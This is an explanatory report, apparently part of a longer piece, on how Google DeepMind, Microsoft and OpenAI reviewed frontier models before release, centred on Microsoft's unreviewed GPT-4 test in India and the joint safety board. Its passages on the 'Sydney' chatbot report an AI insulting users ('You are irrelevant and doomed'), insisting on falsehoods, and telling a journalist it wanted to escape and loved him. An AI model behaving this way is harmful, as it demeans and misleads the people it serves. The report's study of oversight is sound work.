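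A longer report appeared in late June, but the dispute continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the signatories also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, and that the institute and other third parties had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

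Google and the lawmakers disagreed mainly about what counts as a release. Google tied its full report to general availability, the point at which it considers a product finished. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule from then on. Their definition is better for judging a safety review because the risks the review is meant to catch begin with the preview, which somebody who wants help with a cyberattack can use as easily as a finished product.

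The April card did not date the RSC's decision, so readers could not check whether the RSC had approved the preview before its public release. They had to rely on the spokesperson's statement that the tests were complete, which did not identify who had reviewed the results. None of this shows that the RSC failed to review the model. Google maintained throughout that it tested the model before release, and critics complained mostly about disclosure.

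Google published its next major card faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is dated November 2025, the month the model was released, and states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards. The lawmakers' letter may have contributed to these changes, though the earlier criticism had already given Google sufficient reason to make them.

### Hassabis steps back

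On 5 August 2026, Google announced a change in leadership at Google DeepMind (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He wanted time "to focus on the big picture", according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026).

Koray Kavukcuoglu, his longtime deputy and a co-author of the 2022 account of the IRC's work on AlphaFold, took over the unit's daily operations. He became senior vice president, without the title of chief executive, and reports to Pichai. He also remained Alphabet's chief AI architect, and his responsibilities include developing the Gemini models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

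This changed who was most likely to overrule the reviewers. Kavukcuoglu understands internal review from experience, which could help them. But he answers to Pichai for delivering Gemini, and in August 2026 its flagship version, planned for June, was months late. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. In those circumstances, another month's delay for review would be a serious setback.

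Hassabis may still have influence. He co-founded the laboratory, and he and his co-founders negotiated for an ethics board before the sale to Google. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would work on research and strategy concerning AGI's effects on society and have few direct reports. Any influence he keeps over a particular release will therefore probably depend on whether Pichai and Kavukcuoglu listen to him.

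Some staff saw the change as part of a longer loss of independence. Three Google DeepMind engineers, who asked for anonymity, told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". They were describing the laboratory in general, and their comments do not show that anyone had weakened its safety reviews.

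### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

A second change later that month affected the reviews more directly. The Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal email and message board discussions, reported that Google would move about 90 people who assessed AI's risks and social effects from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays the report. DIGITIMES placed the move in early September.

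The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, which are among the dangers the Frontier Safety Framework covers. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. At least some of its work therefore produced the kind of evidence a release review needs.

Some members feared that the move would end their access to the work of Gemini's developers, without which they might not know which questions to ask. An evaluator who hears informally that a new model has become much better at planning laboratory work can test that ability early, but one in another division may learn of it only from a finished document a week before launch. Staff also worried about the independence of their research and their ability to detect threats. Several asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in Google DeepMind, and the company refused.

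Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety. It argued that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The statement, as Blueprint for Free Speech quotes it, does not mention access to the developers' work. A guarantee of access that the developers could not waive would address the staff's worry more directly.

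There is a reasonable case for separating evaluators from the people who build a model, because a shared boss can press evaluators to soften or omit a finding. Google already accepts this argument in part, since it keeps its assurance evaluators outside the development team. But putting evaluators in a global affairs division creates a different conflict of interest, because its leaders have to persuade governments that the company's products are safe and so have reason to dislike an alarming result. An evaluation group that reported to Alphabet's directors would be separate from the developers without having that conflict.

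Google had argued for the opposite arrangement in April 2024, when its *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams from the company's research division would move into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It is unclear how many of the 90 people had arrived in that transfer. Google's reason for the 2024 move is close to the one that worried staff gave in 2026, and Google has not explained why being near the developers had become less important.

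The RSC still existed after the transfer, at least on paper. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still described King as its vice president for responsibility and a chair of the council. Companies often update such pages slowly, so this is only modest evidence that the council was still meeting, and it does not show whether the council still had any say over the Launch Review forum's approvals.

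## How was the joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety board meant to work, and does it still exist?

The joint safety board (DSB) was meant to give Microsoft and OpenAI a common review before a model that worried one company reached the public through the other. The two companies had no shared boss to settle such disagreements, whereas Google owns both DeepMind and the products that use its models, so its executives can settle a dispute between reviewers and a product team.

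The main account of the joint safety board's design is a few paragraphs that Microsoft (2023) wrote for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The paper, issued on 26 October, days before the summit, responded to a government request for Microsoft's safety policies. It presented the board as a step the companies had taken "well ahead of regulation". Microsoft was describing its own good conduct, and the paper contains no example of a review that went badly.

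How much a shared review mattered depended on how freely Microsoft could use OpenAI's models. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* argued that if OpenAI had to hand its models over, its own caution about releasing them would mostly not matter, because Microsoft would decide whether an unsafe model reached the public. The post doubted that Microsoft had full, immediate access, because Bing Chat launched without the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already refined with human feedback. This training method makes a model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. The doubt about access is an outsider's inference, and the post complained that neither company had explained Microsoft's access. If the access was broad, the joint safety board may have been OpenAI's best formal chance to object to a Microsoft launch.

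### What set off a review

A model that reached one of the agreed capability thresholds needed a joint review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a later product. Microsoft's wording could mean that every new use needed a review, or only whichever release came first. For example, OpenAI might put a model into ChatGPT in March, and Microsoft might want to add it to Word in June. Under the first reading, the model would go back to the joint safety board before the Word launch. Under the second, the March review would be enough, and Microsoft's own product reviewers would deal with Word.

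Microsoft did not explain in those paragraphs what the thresholds measured or how high the companies had set them. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models the joint safety board was supposed to review, and could not notice when one went unreviewed.

The order of events is also puzzling, because Microsoft wrote that a review included "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do, but somebody has to know roughly what a model can do before deciding that it has crossed a threshold. The companies must have made an earlier, rougher judgement, and whoever made it controlled which models the joint safety board saw. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a dispute of this kind in testimony for the 2026 Musk v. Altman trial. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to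 bypass an internal safety board. If she meant the joint board, whether it reviewed a model could depend on a legal opinion from one of the two companies.

Reviews could also cover individual changes to a model. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of his dismissal, describes the joint committee as ruling on separate enhancements to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022. Reviewing changes separately makes sense for safety, since a model that is tolerable when it only writes text may become riskier once it can browse the web or run code. It also creates more borderline cases, because someone has to decide which changes are big enough to need review.

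Staff at both companies prepared files for a review by drawing on OpenAI's experience of building models and on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook under which engineers are to identify possible harms, measure how likely they are, and build safeguards against them. Reviewers can use such files to see whether a team was thorough or ran no tests on, say, medical advice. The files are less useful for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a harder question and one that a product team and a safety reviewer are likely to answer differently.

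### Who sat on it, and who could refuse

Microsoft's description of the board did not name its members or chair, say how many seats each company had, or give a voting rule, so it is unclear from the description whether either company could block the other.

A "joint review" could give each company a veto over the other's releases or only a chance to advise, depending on the board's rules. Suppose a joint safety board has three members from each company, and all three OpenAI members object to a feature Microsoft wants to launch. If approval must be unanimous, the feature waits. If a majority decides, the vote is tied, and the outcome depends on whether the rules treat a tie as a refusal. If the board only advises, Microsoft's executives can launch the feature anyway. With a fourth seat, Microsoft could approve its own products by majority vote.

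Some evidence suggests that the companies treated the joint safety board's sign-off as compulsory, at least on paper. In 2024, Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, spoke of the board approving a test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that the board had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements, so its approval was apparently not automatic, though the other two may have been awaiting a decision. Reporters for The New Yorker, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, called the step that Microsoft missed in India a "required safety review".

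There is less evidence of a veto. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the company's safety protocols, including the joint safety board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. Kokotajlo had resigned over what he saw as recklessness and was campaigning for stronger oversight, and he learned some of what he described from colleagues. But Microsoft later confirmed his most serious example, the India test that went ahead without approval. If one company could deploy a model before the board had met, the board could have stopped a launch only when that company chose to ask first.

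Press reports sometimes call the DSB "the safety board", which makes it easy to confuse with OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft became a non-voting observer on that board after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024), and gave up the role the following July. The role gave Microsoft no say over whether OpenAI released a model, and it began at least two years after the companies had set up the joint review.

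### GPT-4 and the "predecessor"

Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the joint process for "several frontier models" but named only GPT-4. Its account of the review is spread across different statements.

The joint safety board probably began in the summer of 2022, when OpenAI gave Microsoft a new model. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Technology Record that the company immediately assembled testers to probe the raw model's capabilities and limits. Crampton does not name the model, but it was probably GPT-4, because she says Microsoft was planning to combine it with web search, and GPT-4 later ran in Bing Chat. Microsoft used the test results to plan safeguards for search, and OpenAI used them to build more safety into the model.

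These tests gave the companies material for the joint review. Microsoft does not give the date of the meeting, any objections members raised, or the conditions they set, so it is unclear how the review affected GPT-4's release.

In his first statement to Roose, in June 2024, Shaw said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a "predecessor" to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. But if the joint safety board dates from 2021, as Microsoft had told the UK government, it is hard to see why a predecessor would still be approving models in 2023.

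Microsoft's wording allows a reading in which both statements are true. It wrote that the companies established the "processes" in 2021 and that they had used "this review process" on GPT-4. Perhaps staff from the two companies began reviewing models together in 2021 under a looser arrangement, and gave the group its formal name and rules some time after the Bing launch. The account of a "joint safety committee" ruling on GPT-4 enhancements in the winter of 2022 fits this reading, since it shows that some shared body was already making decisions by then, whatever its name.

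Shaw may have been mistaken. In the same statement he denied that the India tests had used any OpenAI model, and Microsoft withdrew that denial after Roose's article appeared. In his second statement, as Roose reports it, Shaw said that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later, and he did not mention a predecessor. "Predecessor" may also be Roose's word, because he paraphrases that part of the first statement.

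It seems most likely that an earlier, less formal group approved GPT-4, since this would not require anyone to have been wrong about the date. That would also weaken Microsoft's example, because the review that Microsoft offered the UK government as its leading case may have lacked some of the rules described in the same paragraphs.

### Microsoft's own approvals

Besides the joint safety board, Microsoft had a separate product review that allowed it to measure whether safeguards worked. For Bing Chat, it developed measures of how often jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) succeeded and how often the system produced harmful or "ungrounded" text. Ungrounded text is text that the source material does not support, even if it happens to be true. Microsoft updated these measurements each time it changed the product or its safeguards, so a fix for one problem was less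 likely to hide another.

Product review covers less when Microsoft sells access to a model and a customer builds the product, as with its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft supplies content filters and documentation about the model's limits, but the customer decides whether the model will draft marketing emails or answer questions from patients. Review of the underlying model matters more for those sales, and Microsoft depended partly on OpenAI for that review. In a July 2023 list of commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to refer Azure customers to the red-teaming results that OpenAI made available. For highly capable models that Microsoft might train itself, it promised to have a safety plan before training began and to have outside experts red-team the models before release.

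Microsoft's safety staff are spread across the company. Product groups have designated leads and "champs" for responsible AI, who work with a senior executive in their division and with the central Office of Responsible AI. Difficult questions can go up to the Responsible AI Council. Its chairs in 2023 were Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, who had also led the company's pursuit of the OpenAI partnership. Scott understood the models well and had a strong reason to want them in Microsoft's products. A council led by people this senior can stop a launch, but Microsoft does not explain whether anyone below them can.

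A launch in 2021, the year the joint processes began, shows how much could depend on one executive. GitHub, the code-sharing service that Microsoft owns, wanted to release Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Executives in other Microsoft divisions objected that its mistakes would damage the company's reputation. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, has recalled that he overrode all of them and shipped it. The objectors were not a review committee, and Microsoft gave GitHub unusual independence, so the episode does not prove that a formal refusal would have failed. Copilot's strong sales probably did little to encourage later objections.

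The Office of Responsible AI also sorts products by what people will use them for. Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes three categories of use: restricted, sensitive and unsupported. The office defines the restricted uses and updates them periodically. They carry specific limits, usually on development or deployment. Because the categories depend on a model's purpose rather than its power, a modest model that helps decide who gets a loan could need more scrutiny than a far stronger one that writes poems.

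Microsoft's team for sensitive uses and emerging technologies handles high-impact and higher-risk cases. According to Microsoft figures reported by the technology news site DIGIT, 77% of the cases on which the team consulted in 2024 concerned generative AI, such as voice features in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and a growing number involved AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. DIGIT describes the team's work as "hands-on counselling", which sounds like advice that a product team can decline. By contrast, a product team would have to break a restriction set by the office or get it changed. The 77% figure shows where the demand came from, but judging the team's power would also require knowing how many products it delayed or turned away.

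Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of 2025 again makes capability the trigger for review. Microsoft told the OECD that, under the framework, a model it assesses as high or critical risk needs further review and safeguards before deployment. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will "pause development and deployment" until safeguards improve. This goes further than anything Microsoft wrote about the joint safety board in 2023, because it covers development as well as release and commits the company in advance to stopping.

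In the pledge, Microsoft writes only that "we" will pause, without naming the officers who sign off on whether a risk has been sufficiently reduced. The framework would bind the company more tightly if an officer outside the product's chain of command had to agree before a launch. If the executive responsible for the product's revenue can sign off, or can choose who does, the pledge only commits Microsoft to pausing when it thinks it should.

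### After 2023

In October 2023 Microsoft said it expected the joint process "to evolve over time". Less than two months later, OpenAI published its first framework for dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, OpenAI's directors could reverse management's release decisions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*. Aleksander Madry, who led the preparedness team, told Bloomberg that the guidelines formalised many processes OpenAI already followed. Microsoft has no role in the process Bloomberg describes. OpenAI could have kept the joint review as well, but it no longer needed a joint body for formal review.

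Shaw's statements in June 2024 appear to be the last time either company publicly discussed the joint safety board's decisions. He referred to a predecessor, which implied that its successor existed by then, but he was describing events of 2022 and 2023 and did not indicate how often it met. In July, when Microsoft gave up its observer role, OpenAI announced regular meetings with partners and investors, including Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, to share progress and collaborate more closely on safety and security. Meetings that include venture capital firms are poorly suited to examining unreleased models, so these probably did not replace the joint safety board.

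Microsoft's annual transparency reports are the obvious place to look for an update. The company promised the UK government that the first would cover how its governance systems worked and how they were developing. Microsoft introduced that report in 2024 by promising case studies of how it applied its policies to generative AI releases. In the foreword to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Crampton and her colleague Teresa Hutson wrote that the company would work on more flexible risk management in the year ahead. The 2024 and 2025 promises don't show what became of the review Microsoft shared with OpenAI.

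When the companies revised their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models, so there was still a reason for joint review. By then, however, each company had its own framework for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft can do much of the joint safety board's work alone if it applies its framework to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's safety staff would then have no formal part in deciding what Microsoft does with a model they know better than anyone.

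The 2026 trial brought the old safety reviews back into the news but added little about the present, because Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and could describe only earlier events. In November 2026 OpenAI named two of its own bodies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), as the groups that may review or oversee its safety decisions.

Neither company appears to have announced that the joint safety board has closed. It may still meet, without public mention, when Microsoft wants to use a new OpenAI model. More probably it has lapsed or become a routine exchange of documents between the two companies' safety teams, since OpenAI now explains its release process without mentioning Microsoft, and Microsoft has its own procedure for pausing a dangerous model.

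## What happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India?

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India, months before OpenAI released the model and without the joint safety board reviewing it first. Microsoft has confirmed this, though it first denied that the test involved any OpenAI model. It is much less clear how many people took part, which of the strange replies that Indian users complained about came from GPT-4, and whether anyone at OpenAI objected beforehand.

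### A chatbot called Sidney

By then Microsoft had been running chat experiments in India for about two years. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that "Sydney" was an old codename for a chat feature the company began testing there in late 2020, as Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). GPT-4 cannot have powered the first versions, because Microsoft began exploring that model only in the late summer of 2022, according to *The new Bing* (2023), its paper on how it tried to make the product safe.

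On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. The chatbot had become rude after Gupta told it that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than Bing's AI. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and said, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta also swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose its behaviour.

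The chatbot also got its facts wrong. When Gupta said that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and offered Musk's own tweet as evidence, the chatbot insisted that the tweet was a hoax. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* attributes the error to outdated training data. This is arguably a worse failure for a search engine than the insults, because people use search to find current information.

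A second user, who claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, posted similar replies. In one, the chatbot listed the ways it was right and the user was wrong, and ended with "You are human, and I am bot." Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes a user who thought Microsoft should either remove the chatbot or fix it completely. The support agent who answered on the forum did not seem to know the chatbot existed, and asked whether the post was about a Bing issue.

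Users are a large part of the safety check in a live test because they run into problems that testers did not imagine. But their complaints have to reach the people running the test. Microsoft's engineers may have been reading the conversations directly, in which case the forum agent's confusion did little damage. If they relied on the forum, the complaints went to someone who could not interpret them.

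GPT-4 probably produced at least some of the replies on the forum, but nobody has shown this. Fortune could not confirm that the posts were authentic, although they closely resemble what other people saw the following February. The dates also fit, since Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later exposed the test, placed it in 2022. The name Sydney is weak evidence, because Microsoft had used it for older models. Microsoft later said the test "mixed in" results from the early GPT-4, so a user might have received some answers from that model and others from something else.

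### The launch in February

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Within days, users published disturbing conversations. In the best known, the chatbot told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, but soon began to relax the limit. Jordi Ribas, who ran the company's search and AI work, wrote that very long chats could confuse the underlying model and lead to answers in an unintended tone.

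Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is largely true, because no team of testers can anticipate what millions of people will type. But Microsoft had already tested a chatbot outside the lab, in India, and at least one user there had publicly described the same behaviour eleven weeks before the launch.

On 20 February, Ben Schmidt of Nomic, an information cartography firm, drew attention to the old forum thread. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that he first suspected a hoax because he found it hard to believe that Microsoft had known about the problem in November and carried on. Windows Central wrote that the company had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. Alternatively, the responsible staff may have known, judged rude replies tolerable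 in a limited preview, and underestimated how much attention they would attract.

Microsoft did not comment to Fortune on Gupta's exchange. Its spokesperson told The Verge that Sydney was based on "earlier models" and that the insights from India had helped to inform the new Bing. Most readers would have taken this to mean that the Indian tests used older, weaker technology. The statement was not necessarily false, since an early GPT-4 is also an earlier model than the one Microsoft launched. But it gave the public no reason to suspect that the tests involved an unreleased OpenAI model, and for more than a year there was little sign that anyone outside the two companies suspected this.

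### Microsoft's account of its testing

In April 2023 Microsoft described its precautions at length. Besides the red teaming, testers who weren't trying to misuse the new Bing had used it to look for ordinary shortcomings. Filters checked what people typed and what the chatbot wrote, and the model received standing instructions on how to behave.

Microsoft also automated part of the work. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a program acted as the user in those conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the results using guidelines that staff had adapted from ones for human linguists. Staff refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels agreed significantly with people's, then used GPT-4's labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content.

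This method can test far more conversations than people could read, but it depends on what the experts think to put into the templates. A team worried about users who want help with violence or self-harm may not write a template in which somebody provokes the chatbot by praising a rival robot, although it could have based one on Gupta's post.

Microsoft's paper omits the Indian test from its account of how the company looked for possible harms, where it would matter most. The account goes from testing the bare model to testing the Bing application and then to the limited preview, although members of the public in India were already receiving answers from an early GPT-4 before the preview. The paper's claim that experts tested the new features before the public preview may well be true, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the preview was the public's first contact with the model through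 Bing.

Microsoft also writes that it learned "during the preview period" that very long chats can produce responses that don't fit Bing's intended tone. Windows Central took Gupta's thread as evidence of the same problem in November. Perhaps nobody on the Bing team had seen the thread, or perhaps the team saw it and blamed the user's provocation. The team might also have recognised the problem before the launch but learned only in February that long conversations caused it. This last explanation would reflect best on Microsoft.

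### OpenAI's warning about Bing

In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about putting its early model into Bing. According to Roach's *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, and Microsoft seemed to have ignored the warning. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* says OpenAI advised Microsoft to move slowly.

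That may be too harsh, because Microsoft used a waiting list and widened access in steps. It could reasonably call this a slow launch, at least for a search company. But it released the chatbot before the problem OpenAI had described was fixed, and the problem then appeared.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prefer a slower Bing. The two companies were selling similar products, sometimes to the same customers. Roach, citing the Journal, reports that Microsoft employees complained about restricted access to OpenAI's models and worried that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing. Microsoft could easily discount a warning from a partner that was also a competitor, even if the warning was right. OpenAI also only warned Microsoft; neither Roach nor Warren describes it as refusing permission or using the joint safety board to object.

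A more serious claim appeared in 2026. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, reported that OpenAI had advised against the India test itself and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The article summarised an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker that April. If the claim is accurate, Microsoft knew that its partner opposed the test, so the missed review was not an oversight.

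The claim that OpenAI objected to the Indian test in advance should count as unproven until somebody who took part confirms it. The New Yorker wrote that Microsoft missed a "required safety review", which does not imply that anyone had advised against the test. The claim also fits poorly with Kokotajlo's account, in which some OpenAI employees only believed that the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4. If OpenAI had advised against the test, somebody there must have known what Microsoft was planning, though an executive could have known without telling the staff. Madhyamam, or a report it relied on, quite possibly confused the warning about the wider launch with one about India.

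### Kokotajlo's allegation

The missed review became public because Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was willing to risk most of his wealth. When he left in April 2024, he refused to sign the company's standard exit papers, which barred departing staff from criticising it. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. His were worth about $1.7 million, and he told Roose he was prepared to give them up. In May 2024, OpenAI said that it would remove the clause and that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

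In June 2024 he and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for stronger protection for people who raise concerns. In Roose's article about the group, Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested the new model in India without the joint safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

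Shaw, Microsoft's spokesman, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. On the day the article appeared, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. It acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the group's charges felt so thin. But a reader who trusted the denial would have concluded that the group's one checkable example was wrong.

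Microsoft then reversed itself in a second statement. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run "a small flight" with results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the tests had received approval only afterwards. The Times updated its article, but copies of the first version stayed online. The NZ Herald's copy still contains only the denial, so someone who reads the story there is likely to think Microsoft still disputes it.

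It is not clear why Microsoft got this wrong at first. Shaw may have relied on colleagues who remembered the older Sydney models and did not know about the later test. That would be an innocent mistake, but it would reflect poorly on the company's records. The joint safety board eventually approved the test, so there should have been a record of the approval, and checking for it should have prevented the denial.

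Microsoft's 2023 paper for the UK government named only one example of the joint review, GPT-4. But by its own admission, the company had already tested an early version of the model on the public in India without reviewing it first. This is the only known case in which the process failed.

### How large was the test, and was it a release?

The only public indication of the test's size is the word "small", which in a country as large as India could mean anywhere from a few hundred users to thousands. Schmidt and The Decoder thought that Microsoft had also tested the chatbot in Indonesia, but Microsoft's statements mention only India.

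The later approval of the tests suggests that both companies thought it was needed. Microsoft could have argued that a flight is not a release, though Shaw did not. Search companies routinely try out changes on small groups of users, and a product team might not have thought such a trial required a safety review, which may well be how the review was missed. The distinction matters less to users, since Gupta was talking to the chatbot whether or not Microsoft considered it released.

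The question matters because keeping a test small limits the harm only for some kinds of risk. If a chatbot insults people, showing it to a thousand users instead of a million makes the harm about a thousand times smaller. But if a model could give real help to someone planning an attack, a single user could be enough. A rule that exempts small tests would therefore be reasonable if the risk were rudeness but dangerous for a sufficiently capable model, and a company does not know which kind of model it has until somebody has examined it.

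### The 2026 trial

The test came up again in May 2026, at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without the required review. In his answer, Schizer discussed what a chief executive owes a nonprofit's directors. He had no first-hand knowledge of the test, and his role, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), was to give an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove.

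*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026), a Business Insider report on the trial, says the former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review before its launch in India. The report most likely merged Microsoft's Bing test in India with a later dispute inside OpenAI about a different model. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, a year after the Bing test, and the Mendocino Voice reports the dispute over it without mentioning India.

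Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury that she signed the letter asking for Altman's return after the directors fired him because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to AI safety. Her remark shows that by late 2023 at least one of OpenAI's safety staff had little faith in its main partner, but it is not evidence about the test, since she was comparing the companies as a whole.

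### Did the joint safety board do nothing?

Kokotajlo's most damaging charge was that the joint safety board, once it knew about the test, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely. Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but the statements he reports from Shaw cover only the test, the missing review and the later approval, not how the board found out or what it did next.

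The later approval means that the board did at least consider the matter. It does not contradict Kokotajlo's complaint that nobody stopped the rollout, because approving a test after the event does not stop it. The date of the approval would help to settle the matter, but Shaw did not give it. If the approval came before February 2023, the reviewers may have agreed to the technology after hearing that it behaved strangely. If it came after the launch, Microsoft had already released the product to a much larger group.

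The reviewers may have had a reasonable defence. The public complaints describe insults and wrong facts, which are unpleasant but not catastrophic, and Microsoft was adding filters and planning a gradual launch. The board may also have demanded changes that neither company has mentioned. Kokotajlo was not describing meetings he had attended, so he might not have known about any such changes.

The best evidence for his view is the product itself. When the new Bing opened in February, it still had the fault that users in India had complained about. Microsoft's main remedy was to limit the length of conversations, which took only days once newspapers were writing about Sydney. If the board had made its approval depend on fixing what Indian users had reported, it could easily have required such a limit, although the reviewers might not have realised that long conversations were the cause.

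As far as is publicly known, the Indian test did little harm beyond upsetting some users. The way it ended could matter more. A committee that reviews a test afterward is under pressure to approve it, because refusing would mean admitting that the public had already used something unsafe. A product team that skipped the review and still got approval would also have learned that skipping it had few consequences.

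## What were OpenAI's directors told about safety approvals?

OpenAI's directors relied largely on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to learn what the joint safety board had approved. According to former directors and colleagues, Altman gave wrong or incomplete accounts of safety approvals more than once before the directors dismissed him in November 2023. They say he claimed that GPT-4 features had been approved when they had not, did not tell the directors about a test Microsoft ran in India without approval, and told his chief technology officer that a new model needed no review.

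The founders had planned a stronger role for the directors. In October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose that the two of them be the first members of a "Safety Board", which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later he wrote that the new organisation's bylaws would require the directors' consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes both emails, which became exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. By 2022 the joint safety board was reviewing GPT-4's features, and the directors heard about the results afterwards.

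### The December 2022 meeting

At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the directors that reviewers had approved a variety of features for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the documentation and learned that the reviewers had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. These details come from the April 2026 magazine investigation that Madhyamam summarised. The magazine's reporters interviewed more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business.

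The journalist Keach Hagey tells a similar story in her book about OpenAI, which is the source for the count of approvals in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Hagey writes that Altman told the directors all three enhancements had approval, and that Toner later learned only one did. Her account matches the magazine's if fine-tuning and the assistant were the two without approval, but this is an inference because the magazine gives no total. Both accounts may also depend on Toner's memory, in which case Hagey's adds less support than it seems to.

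It was reasonable for a director to ask about these features, because fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests and a personal assistant can take actions as well as write text.

Altman may have made an honest mistake, such as repeating a colleague's optimistic summary or assuming that pending approvals would come through. GPT-4 was still months from release, so a missing approval did not yet mean that anybody had broken the rules. The directors complained that he had told them a check was complete when it was not, and that they found out only because one of them asked for the paperwork. Neither account reproduces the documents Toner received, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered this charge in public.

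Altman also spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board reviewed it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and director, heard about the test as she left the December meeting, when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

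Microsoft has since confirmed the test and the missing review, but it is still unclear what Altman knew. He may not have heard about the test by December, or he may have seen it as Microsoft's mistake and not worth the directors' time. The employee's use of the word "breach" suggests that some staff already thought somebody had broken a rule. News of that kind would normally reach a chief executive, but no public document shows that it reached Altman before the meeting.

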